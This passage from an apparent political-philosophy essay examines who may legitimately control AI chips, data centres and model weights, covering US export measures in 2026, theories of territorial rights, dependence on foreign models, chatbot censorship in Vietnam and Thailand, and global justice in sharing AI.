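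He then applies it to the large technology companies. Their control over AI is plain. By one count he cites, 92 per cent of the 500 largest American companies used OpenAI's products. Developers also make contested decisions about what counts as fairness or hate speech. The companies' input legitimacy is weak. Users accept terms and conditions because they have no good alternative, so their acceptance does not show that they endorse the arrangement. Some of the people most affected never get even that choice, such as those a police force profiles with software it has bought to predict who will commit crimes. The companies' public consultations have been small and unrepresentative, and have avoided the core of the business.

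Roberts questions the companies' output legitimacy. AI products help in education and healthcare, but they have also led to discrimination in hiring and a loss of privacy. Popularity with customers isn't enough to make the companies legitimate, because a company can win users with subsidised prices and change the terms once they depend on it. He concludes that the companies are only *quasi-sovereigns*, because they have control but lack the legitimacy that sovereignty requires. He proposes outside audits, disclosure requirements and more government oversight.

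### Whose consent counts

Government oversight helps only if governments have the legitimacy that companies lack. Roberts thinks they generally do, because of their social contract with their citizens. But his case study compares companies with states governing their own populations. It doesn't consider a state that controls technology used by another state's population, as happens with export controls.

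Almost none of the people the June order targeted could vote for the government that issued it. A lawyer in Toronto, for example, is not part of the social contract between Americans and their government. By Roberts's own standard, the US government had control over foreign users without input legitimacy, so it was at most a quasi-sovereign over them. Anthropic arguably had a slightly better claim, since its customers had at least accepted its terms.

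Roberts could try to rely on output, meaning the order's good results. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Canadians benefit if American officials keep a stronger model away from such groups. But the order also took the model away from Canadians who might have used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that users in allied countries lost it with no warning or contractual remedy. They also accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, so eighteen days without the models probably did limited damage. The results are therefore mixed. Even if they were clearly good, it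 would be a stretch to count them as a form of consent, because people can benefit from a policy that they reject.

Roberts also can't consistently exclude the Toronto lawyer by counting only the people who receive orders, because he counts the people whom police software profiles, and they receive no orders.

The requirement is too strong if it means that everyone affected has a veto. A rise in American interest rates affects borrowers in Brazil, but nobody thinks the Federal Reserve needs their permission. Similarly, a Chinese army unit's refusal to consent to a ban on selling it chips should not count against the ban.

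On a weaker and more plausible version, people abroad whom a control seriously burdens should get the reasons for it, a chance to object and some review of the decision. This is close to Buchanan and Keohane's standard of openness to criticism and in line with Roberts's proposals for audits and disclosure. The June letter offered foreign users none of these. The November rule does slightly better because it invites comments, though only after taking effect.

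### The moral value of a settled division of authority

Defenders of sovereignty reasonably reply that states disagree deeply about justice and that few would accept a rival as judge. If each state could override its neighbours' decisions whenever it found them unjustified, the strongest states would do most of the overriding. Settled rules about each state's authority prevent many of those conflicts, even if the rules came about by accident and conquest. Brad Roth, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends sovereignty as a vital mechanism for a world in which states disagree about what a just public order looks like.

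The rule also protects weak states. When European empires broke up after the Second World War, the new states gained the authority to regulate their own economies, which colonial governments had held until then. Legal equality was valuable to them partly because they did not gain equal wealth or armies.

The alternatives to state sovereignty may be worse. Kant preferred separate states, despite the risk of war, to one power that absorbed the rest and became a "soulless despotism". In *The Future of State Sovereignty* (2017), Raz also warned that advocates of world government overlook the evils it would breed. He favoured relatively sovereign states under extensive international regulation. Even the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi looks for a good use for sovereignty in *What Use for Sovereignty Today?* (2010), although he and his colleagues have long objected on moral grounds that it protects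 the selfish interests of limited communities and gives rulers opportunities for oppression.

A related reply is that the critics' demand has no natural limit. If a government must justify a chip control morally as well as legally, it must do the same for visas, taxes and oil exports, because each of these also hurts some foreigner. If every decision were open to challenge on moral grounds, nobody could rely on the division of authority, and its benefits would disappear.

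This second reply is weaker. People already demand moral reasons for states' lawful acts, and sovereignty has survived. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia under European Union export rules. Critics asked why, and the Italian government answered that vaccines were scarce in Europe and that Australia was not among the vulnerable countries. Observers could argue about whether these were good reasons without questioning Italy's authority over its exports. Asking a government for reasons is also different from disobeying or invading it. A legitimate authority's order can be mistaken even though people may have a duty to comply with it.

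### Whether the value of the system justifies a single control

The argument from peace justifies having some system in which states have authority over separate territories, but not necessarily the present one. A treaty that guaranteed importing states a supply of chips would leave territorial authority in place and might keep the peace just as well.

The value of a system that lets states control their own compute and models gives much less support to any single control. Private property is a useful comparison. A society may be right to protect farmers' ownership of their grain, because everyone eats better when people can't seize each other's harvests. A farmer who burns surplus grain during a famine still does something terrible. The value of the property system gives the neighbours a reason not to raid farms, but it doesn't justify burning the grain.

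In Hohfeld's terms, the system can support a state's moral claim against interference without supporting a moral liberty to do the act. The June order probably had that protection. Even if the order was a mistake, Canada had good moral reason not to hack Anthropic's servers in response, because the world would be more dangerous if states did that. But whether the order was right depended on how dangerous the jailbreak was, how much the order harmed users and whether a narrower measure was possible, and the value of sovereignty has no bearing on those questions.

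The defence works poorly for the November rule because a settled division of authority would normally leave decisions about data centres in Brazil to Brazil. The US government can say that it is only deciding what to export. But the more it uses future exports to govern the customers of foreign data centres, the less clear the boundary between states' authority becomes, and the defence relies on a clear boundary to keep the peace. Someone who values sovereignty because it protects weak states has a reason to oppose this part of the rule, but could still accept it as an exception if the military danger were serious enough.

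AI may also reduce the protection that sovereignty gives. Ansari warns that chips that can be disabled remotely or locked to a location would concentrate control over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States. Brazil, for example, could keep full legal authority over a data centre that American officials were able to switch off.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. One proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave, so that American models would refuse to help with such violations. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model follows its specification. The measure also wouldn't prevent a cut-off, since a government can withdraw a model without using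 the model to do so.

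## Self-government and territory as moral grounds for control

If conquest doesn't justify American authority over companies in California, something else has to. Political philosophers have several theories of what gives a state the right to govern a particular place, and a government looking for moral grounds to control AI could use one of them. But the theories are about land, so applying them to chips, data centres or weights requires inference.

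Theories of territorial rights are meant to justify a bundle of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* compares this bundle to property, which lawyers divide into separate rights that different people can hold. The central right is jurisdiction, and a government can have it without controlling its borders. For example, Canadian provinces make their own laws on education and natural resources but have no border controls between them. A theory could therefore justify a state's laws on data centres without justifying its export controls.

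A theory also has to explain why a state may govern one place and not another. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines the United States moving its border several miles into Mexico, making the residents citizens and governing them fairly. Most people think the residents would still have a serious complaint, so good government isn't enough to create a right to rule.

### Simmons on consent and property

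Simmons's *Boundaries of Authority* (2016) develops the ideas of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can own land before any state exists, by working it and using it in their projects.
2. Nobody has political authority over people who have not consented to it.
3. Landowners who agree to form a state place their land under its laws, along with themselves.
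4. A state's rightful territory is therefore the land of those who consented, including land that they later sell or leave to others.

This view gives a state strong authority over its willing members but little beyond that. According to Anna Stilz's review of Simmons's *Boundaries of Authority* (2016) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, citizens may control the resources that their way of life depends on if they leave "enough and as good" for others, but they have no special claim to oil that they value only as a source of wealth. In the book's chapter "Borders", Simmons also rejects other theorists' attempts to use self-determination to justify a robust right to exclude foreigners.

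The main objection to the consent theory is that hardly any government has its people's actual consent. Simmons accepts this and concludes that few existing states, if any, are fully legitimate. Stilz replies that the theory treats very different complaints alike. On that theory, Britain's Indian subjects and a resident of Liverpool who never consented to British rule would have the same grievance, although the Indians' seems much more serious.

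The British philosopher David Miller, in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, disputes the first premise, that people own land because they use it. If that were true, he argues, outsiders could take over neglected fields and owe nothing to the surrounding state. Citizens would have to keep working their land to prevent the country's territory from breaking up.

### Stilz on justice and a shared political will

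Stilz (2019), in *Territorial Sovereignty*, starts from Kant's idea that people can't have secure rights without a common legal system. They may therefore have a duty to live under some state, even if they never agreed to. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she set out what a particular state needs before it has the right to rule:

- **Occupancy.** Its people live there without having unjustly taken the land. They have built their lives around the place, which gives them a claim to stay and use it, though a weaker one than ownership.
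- **Basic justice.** The state protects its citizens' security, subsistence, core personal autonomy and freedom to deliberate. It also respects these rights for outsiders.
- **Collective self-determination.** The state represents a widely shared will to cooperate through common institutions. People can share that will while disagreeing about almost every policy.

The last condition explains what is wrong with moving the Mexican border. However fair the new government was, it would rule the residents through institutions they had no part in choosing and don't accept as their own, which Stilz calls alien rule.

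A state that meets the conditions gets jurisdiction and a claim against outside interference. Stilz (2021) adds in *Reply to My Critics* that this claim can protect even unjust decisions, out of respect for the legitimate procedure that produced them. But her book proposes changes to the powers that states now claim over immigration and natural resources, and more autonomy for minorities.

Critics question how much self-government Stilz requires for a state to have territorial rights. If self-determination requires real democracy, many states have no such rights, and it becomes harder to explain why a foreign power would be wrong to take them over. If the standard is low enough to include dictatorships, it is hard to see how their people are governing themselves.

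### Miller on national attachment

Miller's argument starts with the nation, meaning a community with a shared history and public culture. Over generations, a nation irrigates the land, builds cities and buries its dead there, which gives the land practical and symbolic value for the nation. It can protect this value only by governing the land, so it has a right of jurisdiction and a strong claim to decide how the land is used. Miller allows that its rights over untouched natural resources may be narrower than states usually assume.

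By "public culture", Miller means things like a nation's understanding of democracy, the stories its people tell about their past, and their rough agreement on what to spend public money on. The French and the Americans, for example, understand democracy differently. People can share a public culture without liking the same food or worshipping the same god.

An obvious difficulty is that some minorities don't share that culture. Two nations can also have deep attachments to the same city, as in Jerusalem. Miller recommends self-government for minorities, and in some cases shared sovereignty or secession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further problem that neighbourhoods also have cultures that shape places, but few people would conclude that each neighbourhood is entitled to territorial rights.

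### Moore on the self-determination of peoples

The Canadian philosopher Margaret Moore avoids some of these problems by giving the right to a people with a political identity instead of a nation with a cultural one. According to Tamar Meisels's review of Moore's 2015 book *A Political Theory of Territory* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a group is a people if its members think of themselves as a group, want and are able to run political institutions together, and have a history of doing so. Canadians qualify even though their culture isn't sharply different from Americans'. Meisels suggests that a nationalist could answer that political identity is just part of national culture.

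A people that legitimately occupies a place has an interest in controlling what kind of place it is. Moore derives jurisdiction from this interest, along with limited rights over natural resources and over the people and goods that cross the border. The limits come from human rights and obligations to the poor. For example, a rich country may turn away needy migrants only if it meets those obligations in another way, such as through aid or fair trade.

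Moore concedes that her theory identifies the heartland of each people but can't draw exact borders. Her requirement that a people be able to govern itself is a more serious problem, because if a conqueror destroyed a people's institutions, that people would seem to lose its territorial rights as a result of being wronged. Moore replies that outsiders have duties to help such groups and not to interfere with them, but critics find this ad hoc.

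### Three AI cases

The theories can be compared by what each would permit a state to do in three cases. In the first, the Malaysian government wants to regulate a data centre that an American company owns in Malaysia. In the second, the US government wants to control the weights of a model that a private company trains in the United States. In the third, the US government wants to decide who may buy a chip made in Taiwan with American technology.

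The answers in the table are inferences from the theories and concern only territorial rights. A state might have other grounds for control, such as a threat to its security.

| Theory | Foreign-owned data centre on the state's soil | Weights trained at home by a private company | Chip made abroad with domestic technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and property (Simmons) | Yes, if the land came under the state's authority by consent | Yes, if the developer consented to the state | No, though the maker may have accepted conditions by contract |
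| Justice and self-determination (Stilz) | Yes, if the state meets all the conditions | Yes, if it respects outsiders' basic rights | No, and control could amount to alien rule |
| National attachment (Miller) | Yes, because the nation may decide how its land is used | Yes, through authority over the developer, though attachment to land adds little | No, because another nation governs the factory's land |
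| Self-determination of peoples (Moore) | Yes, as part of controlling the character of the place | Yes, with a limited right to stop the weights leaving | No, because another people governs the place |

**The data centre** is the easiest case because it occupies land. On Simmons's view, a buyer of land takes on its existing political obligations, so American ownership doesn't remove the site from Malaysian law. The Malaysian government may therefore regulate the site's water use or its customers, but jurisdiction doesn't make it the owner, so it would need a further argument to seize the machines.

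Newer theories from Cara Nine and Paulina Ochoa Espejo complicate this answer slightly by connecting political authority to places where people must share something, such as a river or a city. If a data centre drew cooling water from a river shared by two countries, the country downstream might deserve a say in how much the centre used. Defenders of self-determination can reply that the two countries could settle this by treaty.

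**Control over weights** depends on authority over the company that trains them. Simmons, in a passage that Miller quotes, holds that a state's property-like claims are strongest over the "property-creating" activities of its willing subjects. Training a model is a good example. A Lockean would still say that the weights belong to the company, so the government could regulate them but couldn't treat them as national property. Stilz's view allows the government more control, because she holds that the law has to define what the company owns in the first place.

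National attachment contributes very little here. A model trained in California on text from all over the world doesn't have the relationship to California that an irrigated valley has. Companies can also move. Miller thinks that people may leave a state with their movable assets but may not take their land out of it, and a model is a file that can easily be moved. This weakens the case for China's review of the sale of Manus, the AI developer that had moved to Singapore. China might be able to enforce duties that the company took on before it left, but the company's original connection to Chinese land gives China no continuing right to control its work in Singapore.

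All four theories lead to the same conclusion about **the foreign-made chip**. A Lockean might argue that American engineers' labour is in the chip, but someone who sells a spade doesn't own the potatoes the buyer grows with it. Any conditions the factory accepted when it bought American tools bind the factory, but not a Brazilian company that later buys the chip.

Stilz does allow a state to coerce unwilling people when this is essential to protecting others' freedom. A chip that was about to guide missiles at civilians might qualify. American officials may be able to stop it because it was made with American technology, but their justification would be the threat to civilians, which would be just as strong if no American had helped to make the chip.

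Ordinary export controls fall in between. If Nvidia wants to ship a chip from California, the United States can appeal to the right to regulate what crosses its border. Philosophers have mostly discussed this right as a reason for keeping migrants out, and an argument for preserving a community's character doesn't obviously apply to exported chips. Moore's limited right over goods is the most useful of the four here. It supports some export control, as long as the state also respects the human rights of people elsewhere.

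### Dependence on foreign models

The self-government argument is more promising for countries that buy AI than for countries that sell it. A tax office that relies on a foreign model could lose it overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, reported that Canada and other countries had become wary of buying American F-35 fighter jets that the United States would maintain. Frazier expected governments to find dependence on foreign AI increasingly untenable too.

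Dependence can also have less visible effects. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that updates and retraining can gradually change how a model behaves, and that a model trained on other countries' data may carry their values. For example, a benefits officer in Jaipur might ask a model whether an applicant's relatives ought to be supporting her, and get an answer that reflects American rather than Indian expectations of family. Frazier adds that models have performed markedly worse in languages such as Arabic, Thai and Punjabi because English dominates their training data.

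Whether any of this threatens self-government depends on what self-government is. *Republican* philosophers such as Philip Pettit think that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On this view, a country is already less free if a foreign supplier has such power over it. Stilz shares some of Pettit's concerns about domination, but asks whether the institutions that coerce people reflect their shared judgment about how and by whom they should be governed. A tax office that loses its software still answers to its own parliament, so in her terms the danger begins later, when a foreign model, or whoever controls it, effectively makes decisions that local officials can't check or reverse.

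The republican view seems to imply that dependence on foreigners is enough to end self-government, in which case no country has it. Singh and Sengupta observe that the United States imports critical minerals for its chips, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud providers. A republican can fairly reply that the United States and China can retaliate against each other, while Malaysia has little to threaten either of them with. This suggests that governments should worry most about one-sided dependence in services they can't suspend, such as courts and benefits.

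Singh and Sengupta offer a model of how much dependence to accept. A government chooses its level of *openness* to foreign AI, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in international networks). The benefits of openness grow more and more slowly as it increases, while the risks grow at a constant rate. Their equations give the best level as:

O* = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1/k

Here *g* is the size of the benefits, *k* controls how quickly they level off, *p* is the risk from each unit of openness and *λ* is how much the government minds risk. The remaining term, *α*, is the weight that the government gives to sovereignty over the benefits of openness. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λ = 1, the best level of openness is:

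- 0.75 if p = 0.5
- 0.25 if p = 1
- 0 if p = 2

Doubling the risk justifies a large reduction in openness, but in this example complete isolation makes sense only if the risk quadruples.

The formula leaves out how much AI capacity a country has at home, so it gives the same answer for a government with a good domestic backup as for one with none. In practice, a backup makes foreign services much safer to use, because losing them does less harm.

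This favours fairly modest domestic control. A government can keep a second supplier, test updates before officials rely on them, and store a copy of an openly released model on machines in its territory. It can also pay for models that work properly in local languages. India's roughly $1.14 billion IndiaAI Mission supports domestic computing infrastructure and multilingual AI tools, although Singh and Sengupta find that the country has no coordinated way to manage models after release.

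The argument gives much less support to banning foreign models for everyone. A Malaysian student who uses an American chatbot doesn't give Americans control of Malaysia's parliament, and a ban would reduce the choices of one of the people whose self-government it is supposed to protect. Frazier also warns that complete self-sufficiency would concentrate power, because AI development needs enormous capital and security officials would direct that capital through approved institutions. He expects military projects to crowd out work on health and education. Among other remedies, he proposes that governments give a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 per cent, to independent public-interest endowments.

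Domestic control can also leave some people within a country without self-government. Stilz holds that persistently alienated minorities may be entitled to autonomy if they can organise just institutions of their own. Singh and Sengupta note that India's central government owns the AI infrastructure, while the states often have authority over language and culture. A model that the central government trained mainly on Hindi could seem almost as foreign to people in Tamil Nadu as one from California.

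### Claims against the supplying state

A threat to Malaysia's self-government doesn't automatically give Malaysia a claim to American models. Self-determination mainly protects a people from being ruled by others, and refusing to supply a people is not the same as ruling them. Americans are a self-governing people too, and a general duty to supply foreigners would limit their decisions about what their companies sell.

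The position changes if the supplier threatens a cut-off to dictate policy. If the United States threatened to withdraw a model from Malaysia's courts unless parliament changed its data laws, it would be using the model to try to govern Malaysia. Of the two American measures of 2026, only the November rule comes close to this.

A supplier may also owe something to a customer it encouraged to depend on it. A country that rebuilt its public services around Kratsios's promise of sovereign AI "under your control" would have a good moral claim to a warning, an explanation and time to switch. But this claim comes from the promise, so a country that received no such assurance couldn't make it.

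The duty Moore describes, to help peoples who lack the capacity to govern themselves, might go further. If losing a model would leave a poor state unable to pay benefits or run its hospitals, outsiders might have to help it keep those services going. They could supply a different model or pay for staff, so even this duty doesn't give the state a right to any particular American product.

Frazier goes further and proposes agreements under which countries would share AI technology by default and have to justify withholding it. Participants would accept transparency requirements and inspections in return for greater access. These negotiated agreements would give importing countries an actual claim, which the theories of territorial rights don't supply.

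### Censorship in Vietnam and Thailand

Governments can also use sovereignty over AI against their own people. The planning model above shows how easily this happens, because one of its four components of sovereignty is "normative alignment", meaning that AI reflects local languages, values and cultural priorities. A chatbot that speaks good Vietnamese would score well on this component, but a chatbot that refuses to criticise the Communist Party might too. Singh and Sengupta ask whose values a sovereign model carries, and with how much democratic legitimacy, but their formula has no term for this.

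*Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by researchers from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reports that Vietnam requires chatbots from both foreign and domestic developers to follow the party line on sensitive topics. Vietnam also imprisons people for posting criticism of the government. In 2025 the Vietnamese technology company FPT announced a $400 million investment in AI infrastructure, and a member of the Politburo said government investment in AI affirmed the country's "historical sovereignty".

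Thailand is a weaker case. In early 2025 a government agency released Pathumma, a language model meant to understand Thai context and culture, and that June it announced funding from an Nvidia subsidiary for further work on a Thai model. Thai law severely restricts criticism of the monarchy. The Freedom House researchers predict that these restrictions will probably carry over to Thai AI systems, but they report no test showing that Pathumma censors its answers.

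In November 2025 Gazzetta, a research lab that studies the media, found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek contained more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively. A model that contains detailed information about a country can therefore be particularly effective at keeping that country's citizens uninformed.

Local AI can still be a good idea. A Thai farmer may get much better advice from a model that understands Thai, and the researchers themselves call it sensible to develop AI that reflects local culture. Foreign models also reflect somebody's values. But a government that defends a local model as an expression of Thai culture should let Thais argue about what that culture includes.

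### Whether a repressive government can appeal to self-government

Stilz's theory gives Vietnam's government a poor defence of its chatbot rules. In her theory, basic justice includes citizens' freedom to deliberate, which the rules restrict. Her "right to do wrong" protects decisions made through a legitimate procedure of self-determination, and a party that imprisons its critics can't treat their silence as evidence that the people share its will. Simmons would reject the defence more readily, because Vietnamese citizens never consented to their government's authority.

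Vietnam still has some protection against other states. Philosophers discuss a similar case, France's colonisation of Morocco. Morocco's government probably didn't respect human rights at the time, but most people think that colonisation still wronged Moroccans. Miller and Moore can explain why, because they give territorial rights to the nation or the people rather than the government. Stilz can partly explain it too, since outsiders don't give people self-government just by taking over their repressive state.

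The answer therefore depends on whom the government is arguing with. If American officials remotely disabled a data centre in Hanoi, the Vietnamese government could object on its people's behalf, much as a bad trustee can still report a theft from the trust. It can't use the same argument against a Vietnamese citizen who wants an honest answer from a chatbot, because the right belongs to citizens like her. Nor can it use the argument to demand American chips for a surveillance system, since even a democracy has no general claim to be supplied with chips.

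Democracies face a milder version of the problem. All of them restrict some speech, and if every unjust restriction cancelled a state's right to govern itself, no state would keep that right for long. Stilz requires only basic justice, so a democratic government that wrongly banned a chatbot could keep its claim against foreign interference, though it would owe its citizens an apology and a change in the law.

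Thailand is harder to classify. It holds elections, so its government can claim a public mandate that Vietnam's can't, but that mandate is least convincing on subjects voters can't discuss freely. If a Thai model ends up refusing questions about the monarchy, the companies that helped pay for it can't excuse themselves by saying they were respecting the Thai people's decision.

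## What is owed to people in other countries

Self-government may explain why Americans can decide what their companies sell, but it doesn't entitle them to ignore the people abroad who are affected by those decisions. The lawyer in Toronto who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, had no say in the matter.

Several writers think a government must justify its controls to people in other countries as well as to its own citizens. Some ask only that the government hear foreigners and give them reasons. Others think foreigners are entitled to a share of the technology, or of the wealth it produces.

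### States as trustees of humanity

*Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2013) argues that a government is a trustee for its own citizens and, in a more limited way, for everyone else its decisions affect. A trustee manages something for other people's benefit and has to account to them for it. Benvenisti compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate cut off by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty now to owning a small flat in a tower block with two hundred families.

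He gives three grounds for this trusteeship:

- **Self-determination.** People should have some control over their own lives. If each nation considers only its own members, decisions in which people have no say will shape their lives.
- **Equal moral worth.** Foreigners matter as much as citizens, so a government that treats them differently needs a reason.
- **Common ownership of the earth.** Each state has exclusive use of part of a planet that belongs to everyone, and owes the others an explanation for it.

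Equal moral worth is the most useful of these for AI. Common ownership of the earth covers the land and water that a data centre uses, but not the model, because a model isn't part of the earth.

The duties Benvenisti derives are modest. A government must take foreigners' interests into account, give the people it affects a voice in its decisions, and accommodate those interests when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss. It may still put its citizens first, but it must be accountable to outsiders to some degree, which in practice means giving them reasons for its decisions.

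The June order did badly by this standard. For example, letting the UK's AI Security Institute finish the evaluation that the order reportedly interrupted would have burdened the United States very little. Officials were able to write exceptions, since they exempted other named organisations two weeks later.

Benvenisti finds traces of these duties in existing law, such as the doctrine that a state must not abuse its rights and the right of foreign ships to pass through straits. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) takes this as support for his theory, because the Court rejected the idea that a sovereign's responsibilities are purely domestic. However, the Court was discussing fairness between generations, and its advisory opinions aren't binding, so the opinion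 is far from establishing a legal duty to consult Malaysians about chips.

McCrudden (2013), in *Comment on Eyal Benvenisti, Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, doubts that the duties are modest. They would apply to every decision that might harm anyone abroad, whereas a duty to respect foreigners' human rights would cover far fewer decisions. They also bind weak states as much as strong ones, so Haiti would owe them to the United States. In the case of AI, American cloud companies could demand a hearing whenever Malaysia regulated its data centres, and would have better lawyers than the Malaysians who wanted the regulation.

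The idea of trusteeship also has a colonial history. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that the earth belongs to all mankind, and used this idea to defend European settlement on other people's land. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, replies that people hold trustees to account because they don't trust them. The duties he proposes restrain powerful states and give them no licence to intervene elsewhere. This answers the worry about colonialism fairly well, but it doesn't stop rich foreigners from using a right to be heard more than poorer ones do.

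*Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (Opinio Juris, 2013) raises a more optimistic objection, that foreign interests already get a hearing in the United States through lobbyists and campaigning organisations. That may be true of a Gulf government that wants to buy chips, but it is much less true of the lawyer in Toronto.

Most of these problems would disappear if a government owed a hearing and reasons only to people its decision seriously burdened. The same limit made Roberts's consent requirement workable.

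### Natural resources and manufactured chips

Being heard does not in itself give people in other countries any chips. Benvenisti says explicitly that his project concerns voice and not redistribution, because global taxes that move money to the poor still treat them "as objects rather than as agents". Theories of distributive justice address who should have the goods.

The American political theorist Charles Beitz argued in the 1970s that nobody deserves to be born above an oilfield. He thought that even if countries had nothing to do with one another, those with few natural resources would have a claim to some of the value of the others' resources. Chris Armstrong, a British political theorist, agrees that nobody earned these resources. Heyward and Lenzi (2021) report in *Special Claims from Improvement* that he defines natural resources as things that would exist even if there were no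 human beings.

The rare earths in chip-making equipment fit this definition, and so do the gas and wind that power data centres. A chip doesn't, because thousands of engineers designed and built it. Many people accept what Armstrong calls the *added value principle*, which lets whoever improves a resource keep the extra value. Suppose the raw materials in an AI chip are worth $50 and the chip sells for $30,000. On this principle, a claim based on natural resources covers only the $50, and the makers keep the other $29,950. A model contains almost no raw material, so a similar claim on it would be worth close to nothing.

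Armstrong rejects the principle because no maker is fully responsible for a price. Nvidia can charge what it does partly because of other people's factories, publicly funded research and customers all over the world. Heyward and Lenzi reply that this shows only that the market price is a bad measure of what the maker added. An engineer could still deserve some reward for making silicon more useful, even if the reward isn't the whole $29,950. Miller, in *Armstrong on Justice, Well-being and Natural Resources*, suggests it is easier to test whether a country's people have done more than others to raise the value of its resources. The United States and Taiwan could make a similar comparison for chips.

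Armstrong himself offers another way to extend the argument to manufactured goods. In *Natural Resources*, he argues that egalitarians shouldn't single out natural resources. Sharing their benefits equally would take money from Nigeria, which is poor but has plenty of resources, and give it to Switzerland. People also inherit other advantages they did nothing to earn, such as a widely spoken language or a relative's intellectual property. Crooked Timber's *Global justice* (2006) makes the same point about the man-made wealth that each generation of Swedes inherits from the last. Similarly, most Dutch people alive today had nothing to do with building ASML, but they benefit from the taxes it pays.

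This broader argument covers the AI industry, but it doesn't give Malaysia a claim to chips. Armstrong would spend the proceeds of resource taxes wherever they would most reduce overall inequality. In a very poor village, the money would be much more likely to go to a clinic than to processors.

People in poorer countries may have a different claim because they help to make AI. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, point out that the industry relies on minerals and low-paid labour from countries that may see few of its benefits. They judge this by what people are actually able to do and be, such as living in good health or having some control over their surroundings (the *capabilities approach*). They cite an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015. That figure covers the whole economy, and critics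 can question how it values labour and materials, so it can't show what AI companies owe. But even without such an estimate, a miner with damaged lungs has a strong claim to safer work and better pay, whether or not he wants to use AI himself.

### Justice in the spread of innovation

*Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009; final version 2011) directly addresses inventions. It starts from the widely shared view that extreme deprivation is unjust when people neither chose nor deserved it, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory of equality. It adds two ways in which the slow spread of an invention can be unjust even without such deprivation.

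The first injustice is *exclusion*. If most people took drugs that improved their ability to think and communicate, and began to work together in new ways, people without the drugs might be unable to take part, like someone in a wheelchair at a courthouse with no ramp. The second is *domination*, which happens when an invention gives its owners unfair political power over everyone else.

AI could plausibly lead to both. Suppose that in ten years most banks, shippers and insurers deal with one another through AI agents, and that firms in one country can't run such agents. Those firms would have the wheelchair user's complaint. The complaint would be weaker today, because several of China's leading models have open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can use.

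The authors' remedy is a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which states would create by treaty. Its main power would be to authorise *compulsory licences*, which let other firms make a patented product without the owner's permission. It would proceed in stages:

1. It puts an invention that is spreading too slowly on a watch list and privately tells the owner.
2. If nothing improves, it issues a public warning.
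3. It proposes a licence for particular countries, lasting perhaps one to ten years, and takes comments for about 45 to 60 days.
4. An assembly votes, and a tribunal can review whether the process was fair.
5. If a country then uses the licence, the institute pays the owner a fair price, set below what a monopolist could charge.

One possible assembly would have 32 members: eight each from rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovative firms. Immediate action would need a super-majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. The proposal doesn't specify the size of the super-majority, but if it were two-thirds, a licence would need 22 votes. The developing countries and charities would have 16 between them, so they could pass a licence with the support of six rich countries, even if every firm voted no.

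The scheme fits medicines much better than AI. A patent is public, so a competent factory can copy a pill once it has permission. A licence to copy Nvidia's chips would be useless to a country without an advanced chip factory, and model weights are secret. Under the scheme, the institute could pay extra for secret know-how, but this requires the owner's cooperation.

They were also trying to solve a different problem, that of companies that charge too much or won't sell because buyers can't pay. Under an export control, the company usually wants to sell and its government stops it. The institute's rulings wouldn't override national law, so it couldn't make the US government issue an export licence. The procedure carries over best to export controls. A body that published its reasons, heard objections and allowed appeals would give Brazil much of what the November rule doesn't.

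### What international law promises

Some official documents seem to promise everyone a share in science or AI, but few create duties for the states that control AI.

| Document | What it offers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | Everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" | Binds more than 170 states, including China, Japan, the Netherlands, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, but not the United States, Malaysia or Singapore |
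| Declaration on the Right to Development (1986) | A right to take part in development and benefit from it | Not binding. The United States cast the only vote against it |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024), which the United States proposed | Encourages states to help developing countries gain access to safe AI | Not binding |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (July 2024), which China proposed | Encourages help with building AI skills and capacity, and a fair and non-discriminatory business environment | Not binding |

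The Covenant is the only one of these that is legally binding, and the United States, the most important state for AI chips, signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Even for its parties, the Covenant is a weak basis for claiming a particular product. It requires each state to take steps towards the rights over time, with the resources it has, and it mentions international cooperation without saying how much a state must give. It also allows states to limit the rights by law for the general welfare, and it protects inventors' financial interests. Brazil could reasonably ask the Dutch government to consider the right to science in Article 15 when it restricts exports of chip-making equipment, but it could hardly use that right to claim one of ASML's machines.

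The General Assembly adopted both AI resolutions without a vote. They concern only non-military AI and mostly use words like "encourage" and "support". The United States proposed the first one while it was restricting chip sales to China, so it clearly did not see the resolution as a promise to end those restrictions.

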